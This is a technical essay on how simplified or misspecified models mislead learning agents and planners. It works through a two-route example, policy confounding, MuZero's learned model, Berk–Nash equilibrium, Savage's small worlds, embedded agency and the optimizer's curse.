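If the old policy could not tell the merged states apart, the weights depend only on how often it reached each one. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) gives them as d(s) / Σ d(u), where d(s) is the long-run share of time the policy spends in s. If the old policy could tell the states apart, its choices also affect the weights, and skilled behaviour can produce more misleading records. Suppose the records come from a person who saw the difference and went only at x. Every recorded "go" then earned a reward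 of 1, so the merged model predicts a return of 1 for taking route 2 and going, which actually loses 2.

Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Starre and colleagues prove that the learned transition probabilities approach the weighted averages as the data grows. They needed a new proof because standard results assume independent samples, and samples from a merged state can depend on one another. In their example, the merged state contains states 1 and 2. State 1 leads to B with probability 0.6 and otherwise to C, and state 2 leads to B with probability 0.4. The process always returns from B to state 1 and from C to state 2, so each outcome affects the next, although the merged state doesn't show which state the process is in. Starting in state 1, the chance of reaching B on the first two departures is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If the departures were independent, it would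 be 0.6 × 0.52 = 0.312, where 0.52 is the overall chance of reaching B on the second departure.

Learning from its own mistakes doesn't lead the agent to the best plan either. Suppose the records cover 100 trips and the agent then starts taking route 2 and going. After 36 such trips, the average payoff for going from the merged state falls below zero, and the planner switches to taking route 2 and staying. The agent then earns 0 on every trip and learns nothing more about going. It never returns to route 1, because route 2 is always 0.2 better in the merged model, whatever the weights.

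Economists call a similar problem the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a statistical relationship estimated under one economic policy may not hold under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. For example, if past data showed low unemployment in years of high inflation, a model fitted to these data would predict that raising inflation reduces unemployment. But if the relationship arose because inflation took people by surprise, it will weaken once they learn to expect inflation and ask for higher wages. The fitted relationship is an average over the expectations people held under the old policy, much as 0.7 is an average over the places the agent used to reach. In Lucas's case the public reacts to the new policy, whereas in the two-route problem only the agent's own behaviour changes.

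Lucas's remedy was to model things that stay the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences and the available technology. The equivalent here is to merge only states whose predictions do not depend on the weights.

### Whether a finer model can hurt a single agent

Refining a game model can make the resulting strategy more exploitable. *A Unified Framework for Extensive-Form Game Abstraction with Bounds* (Kroer and Sandholm, 2018) states that such reversals cannot occur in single-agent settings. Adding one route to the two-route problem is enough to show that whether this holds depends on how the agent uses its model.

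We can add a third route, which carries no penalty and leads to a place z, where going gives a reward of −10 and staying gives 0. In the past, the agent took routes 1, 2 and 3 on 45%, 5% and 50% of its trips, and always chose to go when it arrived. The table shows what a planner does with each possible way of merging the three places.

| Places merged | Plan chosen | Return in the model | Real return |
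|---|---|---|---|
| x, y and z | free route, stay | 0 | 0 |
| x and y | route 2, go | 0.7 | −2 |
| x and z | free route, stay | 0 | 0 |
| y and z | route 1, go | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| none | route 1, go | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With all three places merged, going returns −4.65 on average, so the agent stays and loses nothing. The terrible outcomes at z lower this average enough to hide the error about y. Separating z removes those outcomes from the average, so going from the merged state of x and y appears to be worth 0.7, as before, and the agent goes and loses 2. The finer model describes z correctly, and both models exactly reproduce the agent's past average return of −4.74, but the finer one leads to a worse decision.

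Kroer and Sandholm's claim does hold for the best policy available. As in games, refining the model never removes a policy. In this example, the best available policy earns 0.8 under all five ways of merging, even when the agent cannot tell any of the places apart, because the agent can take route 1 and go. The planner misses this policy because it ranks policies by their returns in the model.

Poker solvers also merge situations, but they keep the real deck and payoffs, and work out how often each hand would arise under each strategy they consider. Merging only forces the player to treat certain hands alike. A solver that handled the two-route problem this way would compare real returns and choose route 1. For a single agent, splitting merged situations more finely could therefore never lower the return.

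The two approaches agree if the agent remembers all its earlier choices and observations, and the data come from an agent with the same information. All the situations in a merged state then follow the same earlier choices, so changing the policy changes how often the agent reaches that state but not the mix of situations inside it. The two-route model goes wrong because it doesn't record which route the agent took. Waugh and colleagues' theorem on safe refinement also rules out this loss of information.

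Tagorti, Scherrer and colleagues (2013), in *Abstraction Pathologies In Markov Decision Processes*, expected to prove that refinement always helps in single-agent problems, but found counterexamples. One uses a line of states, say 1,000 of them. States 11 to 1,000 each give a reward of 1 and end the process. States 2 to 10 give no reward and each lead to the next state, so their value is also 1. State 1 gives no reward and ends the process. If the model merges all 1,000 states with equal weight, it assigns the merged state a value of 0.999, with an average error of about 0.002. Separating the first ten states from the rest raises the average error to 0.005, because the model then assigns all ten a value of 0.5.

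The ten states lose half their value because the model discards the agent's position after every step. The real process never moves from state 5 to state 1. But in the refined model, an agent in the merged group of ten has a one-in-ten chance of being in state 1 at every step, however far it has moved, so it is as likely to end with no reward as to reach the states that give a reward of 1.

Tagorti and colleagues found the same problem when the model gives a range for each value instead of an average. In one example, three states are each worth exactly 3.33, and a model that merges all three gives that number with no uncertainty. Every way of separating one state from the other two widens the range, in one case to 2.89–3.89 for the pair and 3.02–3.72 for the third state. They prove that this cannot happen in systems with no randomness. Their counterexamples contain no choice of action, so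 they show only that separating merged states can worsen estimates. The three-route problem shows that it can also worsen decisions.

### When a neural network does the merging

In these examples a designer chose which states to merge, but a neural network can also merge states by learning to ignore part of its input. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) shows how an agent's own success can cause this. In one of the paper's mazes, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must then reach the goal of the same colour. The reward is 1 for the right goal, -1 for the wrong one, and -0.1 for every step. The agent can remember the signal, and at first it has to do so to choose the right goal.

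A well-trained agent takes one path after a green signal and a different path after a purple one. Its location then reveals what the signal was, so its network can stop using the memory of the signal without losing any reward. If it does, it has in effect merged "here after green" with "here after purple", and the agent's policy ensures that only one of the two occurs at each place.

Suau and colleagues call this *policy confounding*. A simplified description of the state is confounded if its predictions are right for the states the policy normally visits but wrong when something else puts the agent in a state with the same description. For example, an agent that follows its policy to the green goal always earns 1, but if someone places it there, it might earn 1 or lose 1, depending on a signal the description leaves out.

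To test this, they put ice in the middle of the maze, which pushed agents from one path onto the other. Agents trained with PPO, an algorithm that learns only from the current policy's experience, could no longer choose the correct goal. Early in training, their scores had risen on both the icy maze and the ordinary one. Once the agents settled on fixed paths, their scores on the icy maze fell, while their ordinary scores stayed high. The same pattern appeared in two other mazes.

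More varied experience helped. DQN, an algorithm that also trains on stored experience from earlier policies, coped with the ice when it stored 100,000 steps but got worse when it stored only the last 10,000. Replacing 20% of a PPO agent's actions with random ones prevented the decline in the icy maze. In another maze, where the agent had to collect a key before opening a door, random actions were not enough. These are toy problems, and Suau and colleagues did not try to measure how common the effect is in realistic ones.

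Policy-gradient methods make an action more likely in proportion to a score. Suau later studied using the action's *advantage* as that score instead of its estimated value. The advantage is the estimated value minus the average value of the merged state. In the two-route problem, going is worth 1 at x and −2 at y, and the average is 0.7, so the advantages are 0.3 and −2.7. Because nine arrivals in ten are at x, the total effect of x on training is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and the total effect of y is 0.1 × 2.7 = 0.27 in the opposite direction. With plain values, the effect of x would be 0.9 and that of y only 0.2. Using advantages therefore keeps the common state from outweighing the rare one.

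In three simple environments, agents trained with advantages coped with unfamiliar paths, unlike agents trained with plain values. But PPO normally uses advantages, so the earlier failures suggest they are only a partial remedy. Suau also found that the number of samples per update and the way the algorithm rescales advantages made a significant difference. Rescaling cannot help if the agent has stopped visiting the rare state.

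An algorithm can also change which states it merges as it learns. Guan, Maity and Tsiotras (2026), in *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning*, divide a map into regions and require the agent to behave the same way throughout each region. They separate the loss into the error from giving a whole region one value and the loss from using one rule for action throughout it. In one of their grid worlds, a region that was too large forced the agent to choose its moves at random, so the agent could get stuck. Their algorithm estimates the value of each action in a region and in the smaller regions it could be split into, and splits the region if the estimates differ enough. It changes the regions much more slowly than the policy, so that the policy can settle first. In the two-route problem, this method could detect that x and y differ if the agent still sometimes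 visits both.

### Which merges are safe

In 2006 Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman classified merges by what the merged states have in common. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by the same three researchers, summarises their results for five types, from strictest to loosest. The last column is about Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action directly from experience.

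| What the merged states share | Is the model's best plan also best in reality? | Does Q-learning find a best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards, and the chances of moving to each merged state | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action if the agent acts optimally afterwards | Yes | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes | Yes, but its estimates may never settle unless behaviour stays fixed |
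| The best action only | Not always | Not always |

The strictest type of merge, *bisimulation*, is safe however the agent behaves, because every state in the group gives the same predictions and changing the weights cannot change their average. The looser types are safe for finding the best plan, but the model's predictions for other plans may be wrong. For instance, if x and y share only the best action and its value, the predicted value of any other action still depends on the weights.

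A planner can still fail when the merged states share the same best action. Suppose going at y gives a reward of 0.1 instead of −2, so that "go" is the best action at both places. With the old weights, the merged model predicts a reward of 0.91 for going, so the planner takes the free route and gets 0.1 instead of 0.8. The agent chooses the best action once it arrives, but it chose the wrong route. Walsh and colleagues note that methods that search directly over policies may still work with this type of merge, because they don't rely on the merged state's value.

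The looser types allow much smaller models. In one of their examples, a grid world has a position, a colour and a counter. A model must keep the position and the colour to preserve the value of every action under optimal play. It needs only the position to preserve the best action and its value, and only the horizontal coordinate to preserve the best action alone. A planner that uses only the horizontal coordinate finds a worse policy.

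A designer normally has to solve a problem to find out which states share a best action and its value, which removes much of the reason for simplifying it. Walsh and colleagues propose solving several small, related problems and keeping any feature that mattered in at least one of them. They prove that this works if the sample of problems is large. If the sample is small or the new problem is unusual, the model may omit a feature that matters only in the new problem.

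### Value equivalence and MuZero

A different way to simplify is to drop the requirement that a model predict what the agent will see, and ask only that it predict values correctly. Christopher Grimm and colleagues introduced this idea in 2020 as *value equivalence*. It starts from a set of policies and a set of functions that assign a number to each state. For a policy π and a function v, the one-step prediction from state s is

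r_π(s) + γ · Σ P_π(s′ | s) · v(s′)

where r_π(s) is the expected reward in s, P_π(s′ | s) is the probability that the next state is s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. A model is value equivalent if this calculation gives the same answer in the model as in reality, for every state and for every policy and function in the chosen sets. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) narrows the functions to those that matter for long-run value. In effect, the model has to give each chosen policy its true value.

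A small model can meet this standard if the set of policies is small. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that fewer models qualify as policies and functions are added, until only the true model remains.

The choice of policies therefore matters. Suppose a model of the two-route problem keeps x and y separate and gives the right rewards for going, but wrongly assigns a reward of 5 to staying at y. The model is value equivalent for every policy that always goes, so if the agent has always gone, tests based on its past behaviour won't reveal the error. A planner using the model would take route 2 and stay at y, expecting a reward of 5 but getting 0. Requiring the model to give the correct value for every policy that makes a fixed choice in each state would rule this model out, and would guarantee that the best plan in the model is also best in reality.

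*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls value equivalence a local criterion because it covers only the chosen policies and functions. The paper argues that a safe model must never reverse the true order of any two policies the planner might consider. The merged two-route model fails this test because it ranks taking route 2 and going above taking route 1 and going.

DeepMind's MuZero is the best-known system whose design fits this idea. It reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model. The model predicts future rewards, values and likely actions, but not the next board position or screen image. MuZero trains it on sequences of moves from its own play.

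*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how well such a model predicts the results of unfamiliar behaviour. The researchers trained 30 agents on each of Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, then compared the learned models' predictions with what really happened.

Even for MuZero's own behaviour, the predictions were accurate only over short horizons. The error grew steadily as the number of steps approached the number used in training, which was five for Breakout and ten for the other two tasks. A further test covered every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other tasks. The less likely MuZero was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error tended to be. This pattern seemed to become clearer with training, perhaps because MuZero's behaviour became less varied.

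No sensible policy would choose many of these sequences, so He and colleagues also tested each model on the same agent's policies from other points in training. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about the better policies the agent learned later. A planner with such a model may fail to recognise a better policy when it considers one. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five steps are too few for differences in reward to appear.

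These errors limited what planning could achieve. MuZero's search normally favours actions that are likely under its policy network, which is trained to imitate MuZero's past choices. When He and colleagues removed this preference and let the search explore freely, planning with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It worked to some extent in Cart Pole, but far less well than the same search with the true rules. With the preference restored, planning with the learned model improved on the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than planning with the true rules did, and it brought no improvement in Breakout.

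The full MuZero system still performed much better with its search than without it throughout training. For the planning test, He and colleagues had removed the network that estimates the value of positions at the end of the search, and this network may account for part of the difference. They also found that the preference for familiar actions keeps the search where the model is more accurate. In Cart Pole, after 2,000 training steps, the model's prediction errors along the searched paths were smaller with the preference than without it. So the normal system mostly avoids its model's worst errors, and we can learn little about them from its scores.

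These tests don't establish why the model is wrong about unfamiliar behaviour. The network may have merged states that only its usual policy keeps apart, as in the icy maze, or it may have seen too few examples of unlikely actions. He and colleagues also didn't test the board games that made MuZero famous, and they caution against extending the results to systems that train their models differently.

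## Learning when no available model is true

More data will eventually correct a model that is wrong because its learner saw too few examples. But when the form of the models rules out the truth, as when every model the learner can consider leaves out the same distinction, more data can only help it find the least bad one.

Suppose a coin is fair, but a learner considers only two hypotheses: that it lands heads 40% of the time, or 70%. The learner starts by giving each a probability of one half. After every toss it applies Bayes' rule, which multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the chance of the result under that hypothesis, then rescales so that the two add up to one. Both hypotheses are false, but the learner can't assign probability to any other. After 50 heads and 50 tails, it favours 40% over 70% by about 800 to 1.

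The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how far a model Q is from the true probabilities P:

K(P, Q) = Σ P(y) · ln(P(y) / Q(y))

The sum runs over the possible observations y. The divergence is zero only if the model gives every observation its true probability, and infinite if the model rules out something that can happen. For the fair coin, it is 0.020 for the 40% hypothesis and 0.087 for the 70% hypothesis. The difference, 0.067, is the average amount each toss adds to the logarithm of the odds in favour of the 40% hypothesis. Over 100 tosses the average total is 6.7, and an increase of that size multiplies the odds by e^6.7, or about 800.

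Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions a learner's beliefs end up confined to the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, showed that beliefs in models with infinitely many parameters also concentrate near the closest hypotheses.

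If the truth is among the hypotheses, it is the only member of the set of best-fitting hypotheses, and learning succeeds. Otherwise the set may have several members, and Berk found that the learner's beliefs need not settle on any one of them. Suppose the learner thinks a fair coin lands heads either 40% or 60% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. When heads are ten ahead, the learner favours 60% by 58 to 1, and when tails are ten ahead, it favours 40% by as much. Because the coin is fair, heads and tails will each be far ahead infinitely many times, so the learner never stops switching between near certainty in one false hypothesis and near certainty in the other.

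"Closest" here means closest on the observations the learner gets. The closest hypothesis can still be badly wrong about rare situations, and situations that never arise don't affect which hypothesis is closest.

### When the learner's choices produce the data

A learner's beliefs don't affect how a coin lands, but when an agent acts on its beliefs, they affect what it observes. In the two-route problem, the agent treats the two destinations as one, so all its hypotheses falsely assume that going gives the same average reward after either route. Each hypothesis is a number q, the probability that going gives a reward of 1 rather than −2. The expected reward from going is 3q − 2, which is positive only if q is above 2/3. In reality, going always gives 1 after route 1, which carries a penalty of 0.2, and always gives −2 after route 2, which has no penalty.

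| What the agent keeps doing | Best-fitting q | What the model then recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Route 1, go | 1 | Route 2, go |
| Route 2, go | 0 | Route 2, stay |
| Route 1, stay | any | Route 2, go or stay |
| Route 2, stay | any | Route 2, stay (if q is below 2/3) |

The best plan, worth 0.8, cannot last. An agent that follows it gets 1 every time it goes, concludes that going always yields 1, and switches to route 2 to save the 0.2. If it has made 1,000 successful trips and weighs all its records equally, it then loses 2 about 500 times before it stops going, and a longer record of success would lead to more losses.

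An agent that refits its model using only the last 100 times it went gives up after about 26 losses, instead of the 36 it took with all the original records. But it still settles on route 2 and staying, where it never sees evidence of the plan worth 0.8.

Game theorists call this kind of resting point a *self-confirming equilibrium*. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines it for games as a situation in which each player's strategy is the best one given their beliefs, and those beliefs are right about everything that happens along the path of play. Beliefs about moves nobody makes can be wrong, and play never contradicts them. For example, the agent that stays on route 2 expects 0 and gets 0.

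*Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) traces both ideas in its title to a false belief about untried behaviour, but argues that the belief affects each differently. The two-route agent illustrates both. It first takes route 2 because of a false belief and learns from experience that it was wrong, as in the Lucas critique. Another false belief then keeps it off route 1, so it never discovers that mistake, as in a self-confirming equilibrium.

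### Expecting others to behave as they do on average

People also merge situations when they predict each other's behaviour. In *Analogy-based expectation equilibrium*, Jehiel (2005) assumes that players group the points where others move into *analogy classes* and learn only the average behaviour in each class. In equilibrium, these averages are correct and each player chooses the best response to them.

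*Analogy-based expectation equilibrium* examines the centipede game, among other applications. In a ten-turn version, two players take turns either stopping the game or passing. A player who passes loses 1, and the other player gains 3. On the last turn, player two should stop, because passing would lose 1 and bring nothing in return. Player one should therefore stop on the turn before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier turn, so player one should stop at once, leaving both with 0.

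Now suppose each player knows how often the other passes, but not on which turns. Player one always passes. Player two passes four times and stops on the last turn, so player one correctly learns that player two passes 80% of the time. On player one's final turn, passing gives up 1 for what seems to be an 80% chance of 3, an expected gain of 1.4. But player two always stops on the next turn, so player one loses 1 every time. Player two knows that player one always passes, and so has no reason to stop earlier.

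Player one could play this game forever without finding an error in the 80% figure, because only a separate record for each turn would reveal it. Yet with this mistake, player one ends up with 7 and player two with 11, whereas both would get nothing if they reasoned flawlessly. A false model also changes what other players do, and a player sometimes gains more from that change than from having an accurate model.

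The result depends on how players group the turns, which the theory takes as given. Two decades later, Jehiel (2026), in *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*, still lists explaining where the groups come from as one of the next steps for research.

### Berk–Nash equilibrium

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, combine Berk's result with the feedback from actions to data. They measure how badly a hypothesis θ fits by averaging its divergence over the agent's own actions. For an agent without private information,

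K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(x) · K(P(· | x), Q_θ(· | x))

where σ(x) is how often the agent takes action x, P(· | x) gives the true probabilities of its consequences, and Q_θ(· | x) gives those the hypothesis predicts. An action the agent never takes has a weight of zero. A *Berk–Nash equilibrium* is a strategy that is optimal given the agent's belief, where the belief includes only hypotheses that fit best under that same strategy. With several players, this must hold for each of them. Jehiel's equilibrium is a special case, and when the true model is among the hypotheses, every Berk–Nash equilibrium is self-confirming.

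In the two-route problem, the only Berk–Nash equilibrium is to take route 2 and stay, and experimenting doesn't help. If the agent tried going equally often after each route, the best fit would be q = 1/2, which makes going worth −0.5, so it would still stay. If it experimented mostly on route 1, it would attribute its success there to going in general and start going on route 2.

Experiments can help when the agent's own habits create the misleading pattern. Esponda and Pouzo describe an instructor who praises good performances and criticises bad ones, when each performance is pure luck. Students therefore tend to improve after criticism and get worse after praise. An instructor who doesn't allow for luck concludes that criticism works, and starts criticising above-average students too. If the instructor praised and criticised at random, the apparent difference would disappear.

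Their example of a seller shows how well a false model can pass an ordinary check. The seller has no costs and can charge 2 or 10. Customers buy an average of 34 units at the low price, which brings in 68, and 2 units at the high price, which brings in 20. These averages fit the line 42 − 4 × price. The seller assumes that average sales follow a line a − b × price, but considers only values of a from 33 to 40 and of b from 3 to 3.5.

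If the seller always charges 2, the best-fitting line is 40 − 3 × price. It correctly predicts 34 sales at that price but also predicts 10 sales at a price of 10, for a revenue of 100. So the seller tries 10, sells too little and goes back to 2. The only equilibrium is to charge 2 in 35 out of 36 periods and 10 in the other, which makes the best-fitting line 40 − 3⅓ × price.

| Price | Share of periods | Predicted revenue | Real revenue |
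|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35/36 | 66.7 | 68 |
| 10 | 1/36 | 66.7 | 20 |
| Average | | 66.7 | 66.7 |

The model overestimates revenue at the high price by more than a factor of three, but its average prediction is exactly right, because the errors in predicted revenue cancel out at the best-fitting slope here. An accountant who compared total forecasts with total takings would find nothing wrong. The mistake costs the seller only about 2% of the best possible revenue, since the seller rarely charges 10.

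A false model can also be harmless. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a worker chooses how much to earn without understanding that the tax rate rises with income. Suppose, with all amounts in thousands of dollars, that the tax on an income of z is z²/200, earning z takes effort worth another z²/200, and income has no random part. The best choice is to earn 50, which leaves 25 after tax and effort. A worker who thinks every dollar is taxed at the average rate settles at about 67 and is left with about 22. A worker who instead believes in a fixed charge plus a constant rate learns the true rate on the last dollar earned and settles at exactly 50. This worker is wrong about the tax on almost every other income, but the errors don't affect the decision. They could matter after a large change in how much effort earning takes, until the worker re-estimated the charge and the rate.

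Esponda and Pouzo prove that if players' behaviour settles down, it settles at a Berk–Nash equilibrium, but they don't prove that it will settle down. Their main proof covers players who consider only the current period's payoff, with small random changes to payoffs. It also assumes that if a hypothesis rules out something that really happens, there are hypotheses arbitrarily close to it that allow it. In *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) stress that a learner's actions don't always converge.

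### Small worlds

The two tax models raise the general question of when a simplified description leads to the same choice as a fuller one. The statistician Leonard Savage faced this question because his theory of rational choice, in its pure form, requires a person to list every possible state of the world and choose one policy for life. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, calls this "utterly ridiculous", since nobody could plan even a picnic that way. People instead isolate a *small world*, with a few states and a few outcomes, and apply the theory there.

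His example is a man called Jones who is choosing between a sedan and a convertible. The value of owning the convertible depends on things the small world leaves out, such as whether Jones gets a long holiday somewhere warm. An outcome that seems definite in the small world is therefore a gamble in the *grand world*, the full description.

Suppose next summer is equally likely to be sunny or rainy, and the convertible is worth 3 more than the sedan in a sunny summer and 1 more in a rainy one, or 2 more on average. Someone offers Jones a ticket that gives him the convertible if the summer is sunny and the sedan if it is rainy. In the small-world calculation, which uses the average advantage, the ticket is worth ½ × 2 = 1 more than the sedan. It is really worth ½ × 3 = 1.5 more, because Jones gets the convertible only in a sunny summer. If he relies on the small-world calculation, he will choose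 a sedan with extras worth 1.2 over the more valuable ticket.

Savage works out when the two calculations agree. For any two outcomes f and g and any small-world event B that could occur,

E(f − g | B) = E(f − g)

Learning which small-world event has occurred must not change the expected difference in value between the outcomes. This condition holds if the prize depends on a number drawn from a drum, because the number is unrelated to how useful a convertible is. It fails if the prize depends on the weather, because the weather affects how useful a convertible is.

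Consistent choices don't prove that the condition holds, because a small world can meet all of Savage's consistency tests and still have probabilities that don't match the grand world's. If Jones ranks such tickets by their real worth, for example, he behaves like someone who uses the average value of the convertible and thinks a sunny summer has a probability of ½ × 3/2 = ¾. Savage thought people were unlikely to be fooled this way, but he admitted that he had no practical test for the condition, because checking it requires the grand world that the simplification was meant to avoid.

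Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, complains that modern Bayesians treat Savage's theory as the rational way to choose in all circumstances. Savage ridiculed a narrower idea, that people should plan their whole lives in detail. But he thought people could apply his theory only after choosing a small world, and he could give no complete rules for choosing one.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory removes part of the problem by attaching values to combinations of an act and a state instead of to outcomes alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the formula for an act A and a set of states Sᵢ, exactly one of which is true:

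EU(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ | A) · U(A and Sᵢ)

Splitting a state into finer ones doesn't change the total, provided the value of each coarse combination is the correct average of the values of the finer combinations inside it. This property is called *partition invariance*. Jones's ticket is worth 1.5 whether or not he lists the weather as a separate state, because the value of "take the ticket" already reflects that he gets the convertible only in sunny summers.

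James Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999) presents a more general theory with the same property. According to Weirich's *Savage, Leonard James*, this theory achieves Savage's goal of letting people calculate with small worlds. It works whether the probabilities describe what an act would cause or what it would be evidence for.

Partition invariance specifies what the coarse values should be, but not how to find them. "Take route 2 and go" is worth −2 however finely the agent divides the destinations. Neither Jeffrey's formula nor Joyce's would have shown the agent that the merged model's original value of 0.7 was the wrong average.

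### An agent inside the world it models

Learning theorists often avoid these problems by assuming *realizability*, meaning that the learner gives the true description of its environment nonzero probability from the start. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that an agent that is part of its environment cannot rely on this assumption.

Their first reason is that a complete model of the world would include the agent, and so a complete model of the agent's own model, which would have to be as big as the whole agent. Self-reference is another obstacle. Suppose someone has to map the final route of a road still under construction, and the builders will look at the map and build the road somewhere else. Any map they see will be wrong. A similar problem arises in rock-paper-scissors if both players try to win and each can predict the other better than chance.

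Game theory avoids that contradiction by letting players randomise, but a Nash equilibrium assumes the players already know what to expect from each other. Learning this is harder, because each player must start with a hypothesis that matches the other's true behaviour, and the other is learning too. Demski and Garrabrant describe a general solution, called *reflective oracles*, but it requires agents with unlimited computing power.

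Bayesian learning has one guarantee that holds even when none of the learner's hypotheses is true. Suppose the learner initially gives a hypothesis h the probability π(h). The learner's probability for any sequence of observations is then at least π(h) times h's probability for that sequence. If we score predictions by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, the learner's total score is never more than ln(1/π(h)) below that of h. For a hypothesis that starts at one in a thousand, this limit is about 6.9, regardless of the number of observations.

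This guarantee covers only predictions of what the learner observes. Demski and Garrabrant point out that beliefs may still oscillate forever, as with the fair coin. Stated probabilities may not match real frequencies, and the learner may misidentify what causes what. Good predictions don't imply good decisions either. The agent that always takes route 2 and stays predicts its income perfectly but gives up 0.8 on every trip.

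Even the most powerful theoretical learner has this gap. AIXI, an idealised agent proposed by Marcus Hutter, considers every environment that a computer program could generate. Its predictions are nearly as good as those of any computable predictor, whether or not the world is computable. But existing proofs that it acts well assume that the true environment is among those it considers. AIXI is also uncomputable, so it is far bigger than any world it considers, whereas a real agent is smaller than its world.

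Demski and Garrabrant accept that a small agent might store the truth in compressed form, for instance as the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe. But to apply Bayes' rule, the agent needs the probability that each hypothesis assigns to each observation, and it can't calculate this if it can't work out what its laws imply. In practice it has to reason with coarser models, about tables and chairs instead of particles, and these can contradict one another. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that such an agent needs a different theory of learning, because an approximation to Bayes' rule that takes less computation would not solve these problems. Infra-Bayesian decision rules, which don't require any single hypothesis to describe the world completely, are one attempt to provide such a theory.

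## How planning seeks out a model's errors

A learner may still predict its usual observations well when all its hypotheses are false. Planning requires more of the model, because a planner compares many courses of action, including ones nobody has tried, and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. A plan can look best because it is good or because the model overrates it. The more plans the planner compares, the more likely it is to find one that the model badly overrates.

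Suppose every plan is really worth 0, and the model's estimate of each is off by an independent random amount from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. But the highest of ten estimates averages 1.54, and the highest of 1,000 averages 3.24. For n plans, the average follows from an integral in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022):

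n ∫ x · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ · φ(x) dx

where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the probability that an estimate falls below x.

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the highest of several unbiased estimates never underestimates the chosen plan's value on average. Let A be the plan with the highest estimate and B the plan with the highest real value. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's real value is no higher than B's, so the model overrates A by at least as much as it overrates B. The error in B's estimate averages zero, so the error in A's estimate averages zero or more.

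If all plans are worth 0, a planner that chooses an overrated one gets less than the model predicted but loses nothing by the choice. It does lose something if a better plan was available. Suppose there is also a familiar plan, which the model correctly values at 1. The planner chooses it only if the model rates no unfamiliar plan higher.

| Unfamiliar plans compared | Average estimate for the best-looking one | Chance that the planner chooses it | Average real return |
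|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 40% | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 82% | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | almost 100% | almost 0 |

The optimizer's curse is smaller when the options differ more in true value. With three options worth −1, 0 and 1, the average overestimate is 0.54, and with options worth −3, 0 and 3, it is 0.07. Smith and Winkler's original paper gave the first figure as 0.22, which they corrected in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) after finding an error in their simulation.

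Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior belief about what such plans are usually worth. Someone who knew that unfamiliar plans are worth 0 would ignore an estimate of 3. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities would come from, and a learner whose hypotheses are all false has no good source for them.

Optimisation can also exploit the errors of a model that is highly accurate on its training data, as *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) points out. Researchers often overlook this. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) surveyed 53 papers that used models to estimate the benefit of new decision rules. It found that 25 defended their estimates by citing the model's accuracy, and 19 by saying the estimates were stable, for example when recomputed from random subsets of the data. Neither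 defence rules out apparent gains that exist only because of selection, even when the data come from a randomised trial.

### Errors that the plans share

Errors in the estimates for different options are rarely independent. An oil company that compares ways to develop a field may use the same estimate of the oil in the ground for all of them. If that estimate is too high, every option looks too good, but their ranking may not change.

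Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options, each of which the model overrates or underrates by one unit. If the errors are always the same, the chosen option's estimate is right on average. If they are independent, the average overestimate is 0.5. If they are always opposite, one option is always overrated and gets chosen, so the overestimate is 1.

If the errors are normally distributed and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the average overestimate is multiplied by √(1−ρ). At a correlation of 0.75, the best-looking of ten plans appears to be worth 0.77 instead of 1.54, and the best-looking of 1,000 appears to be worth 1.62 instead of 3.24. Correlation helps only if all the options share the error. If the model overrates every unfamiliar plan but not the familiar one, the planner still makes the wrong choice.

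In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) measured how much shared errors matter for models that predict the results of a robot's actions from images. For each situation, they ran the same 128 candidate plans in a simulator and checked which one each model would have chosen. Further training reduced prediction error by 23% in two cases. In one, this closed half the gap between the model's choices and those based on the true outcomes. In the other, the choices did not improve, because training had removed errors that didn't affect which plan looked best. Across 18 such comparisons, improvement in the choices correlated more strongly with reduction in the part of the error that can reorder plans (rank correlation 0.82) than with reduction in total error (0.61).

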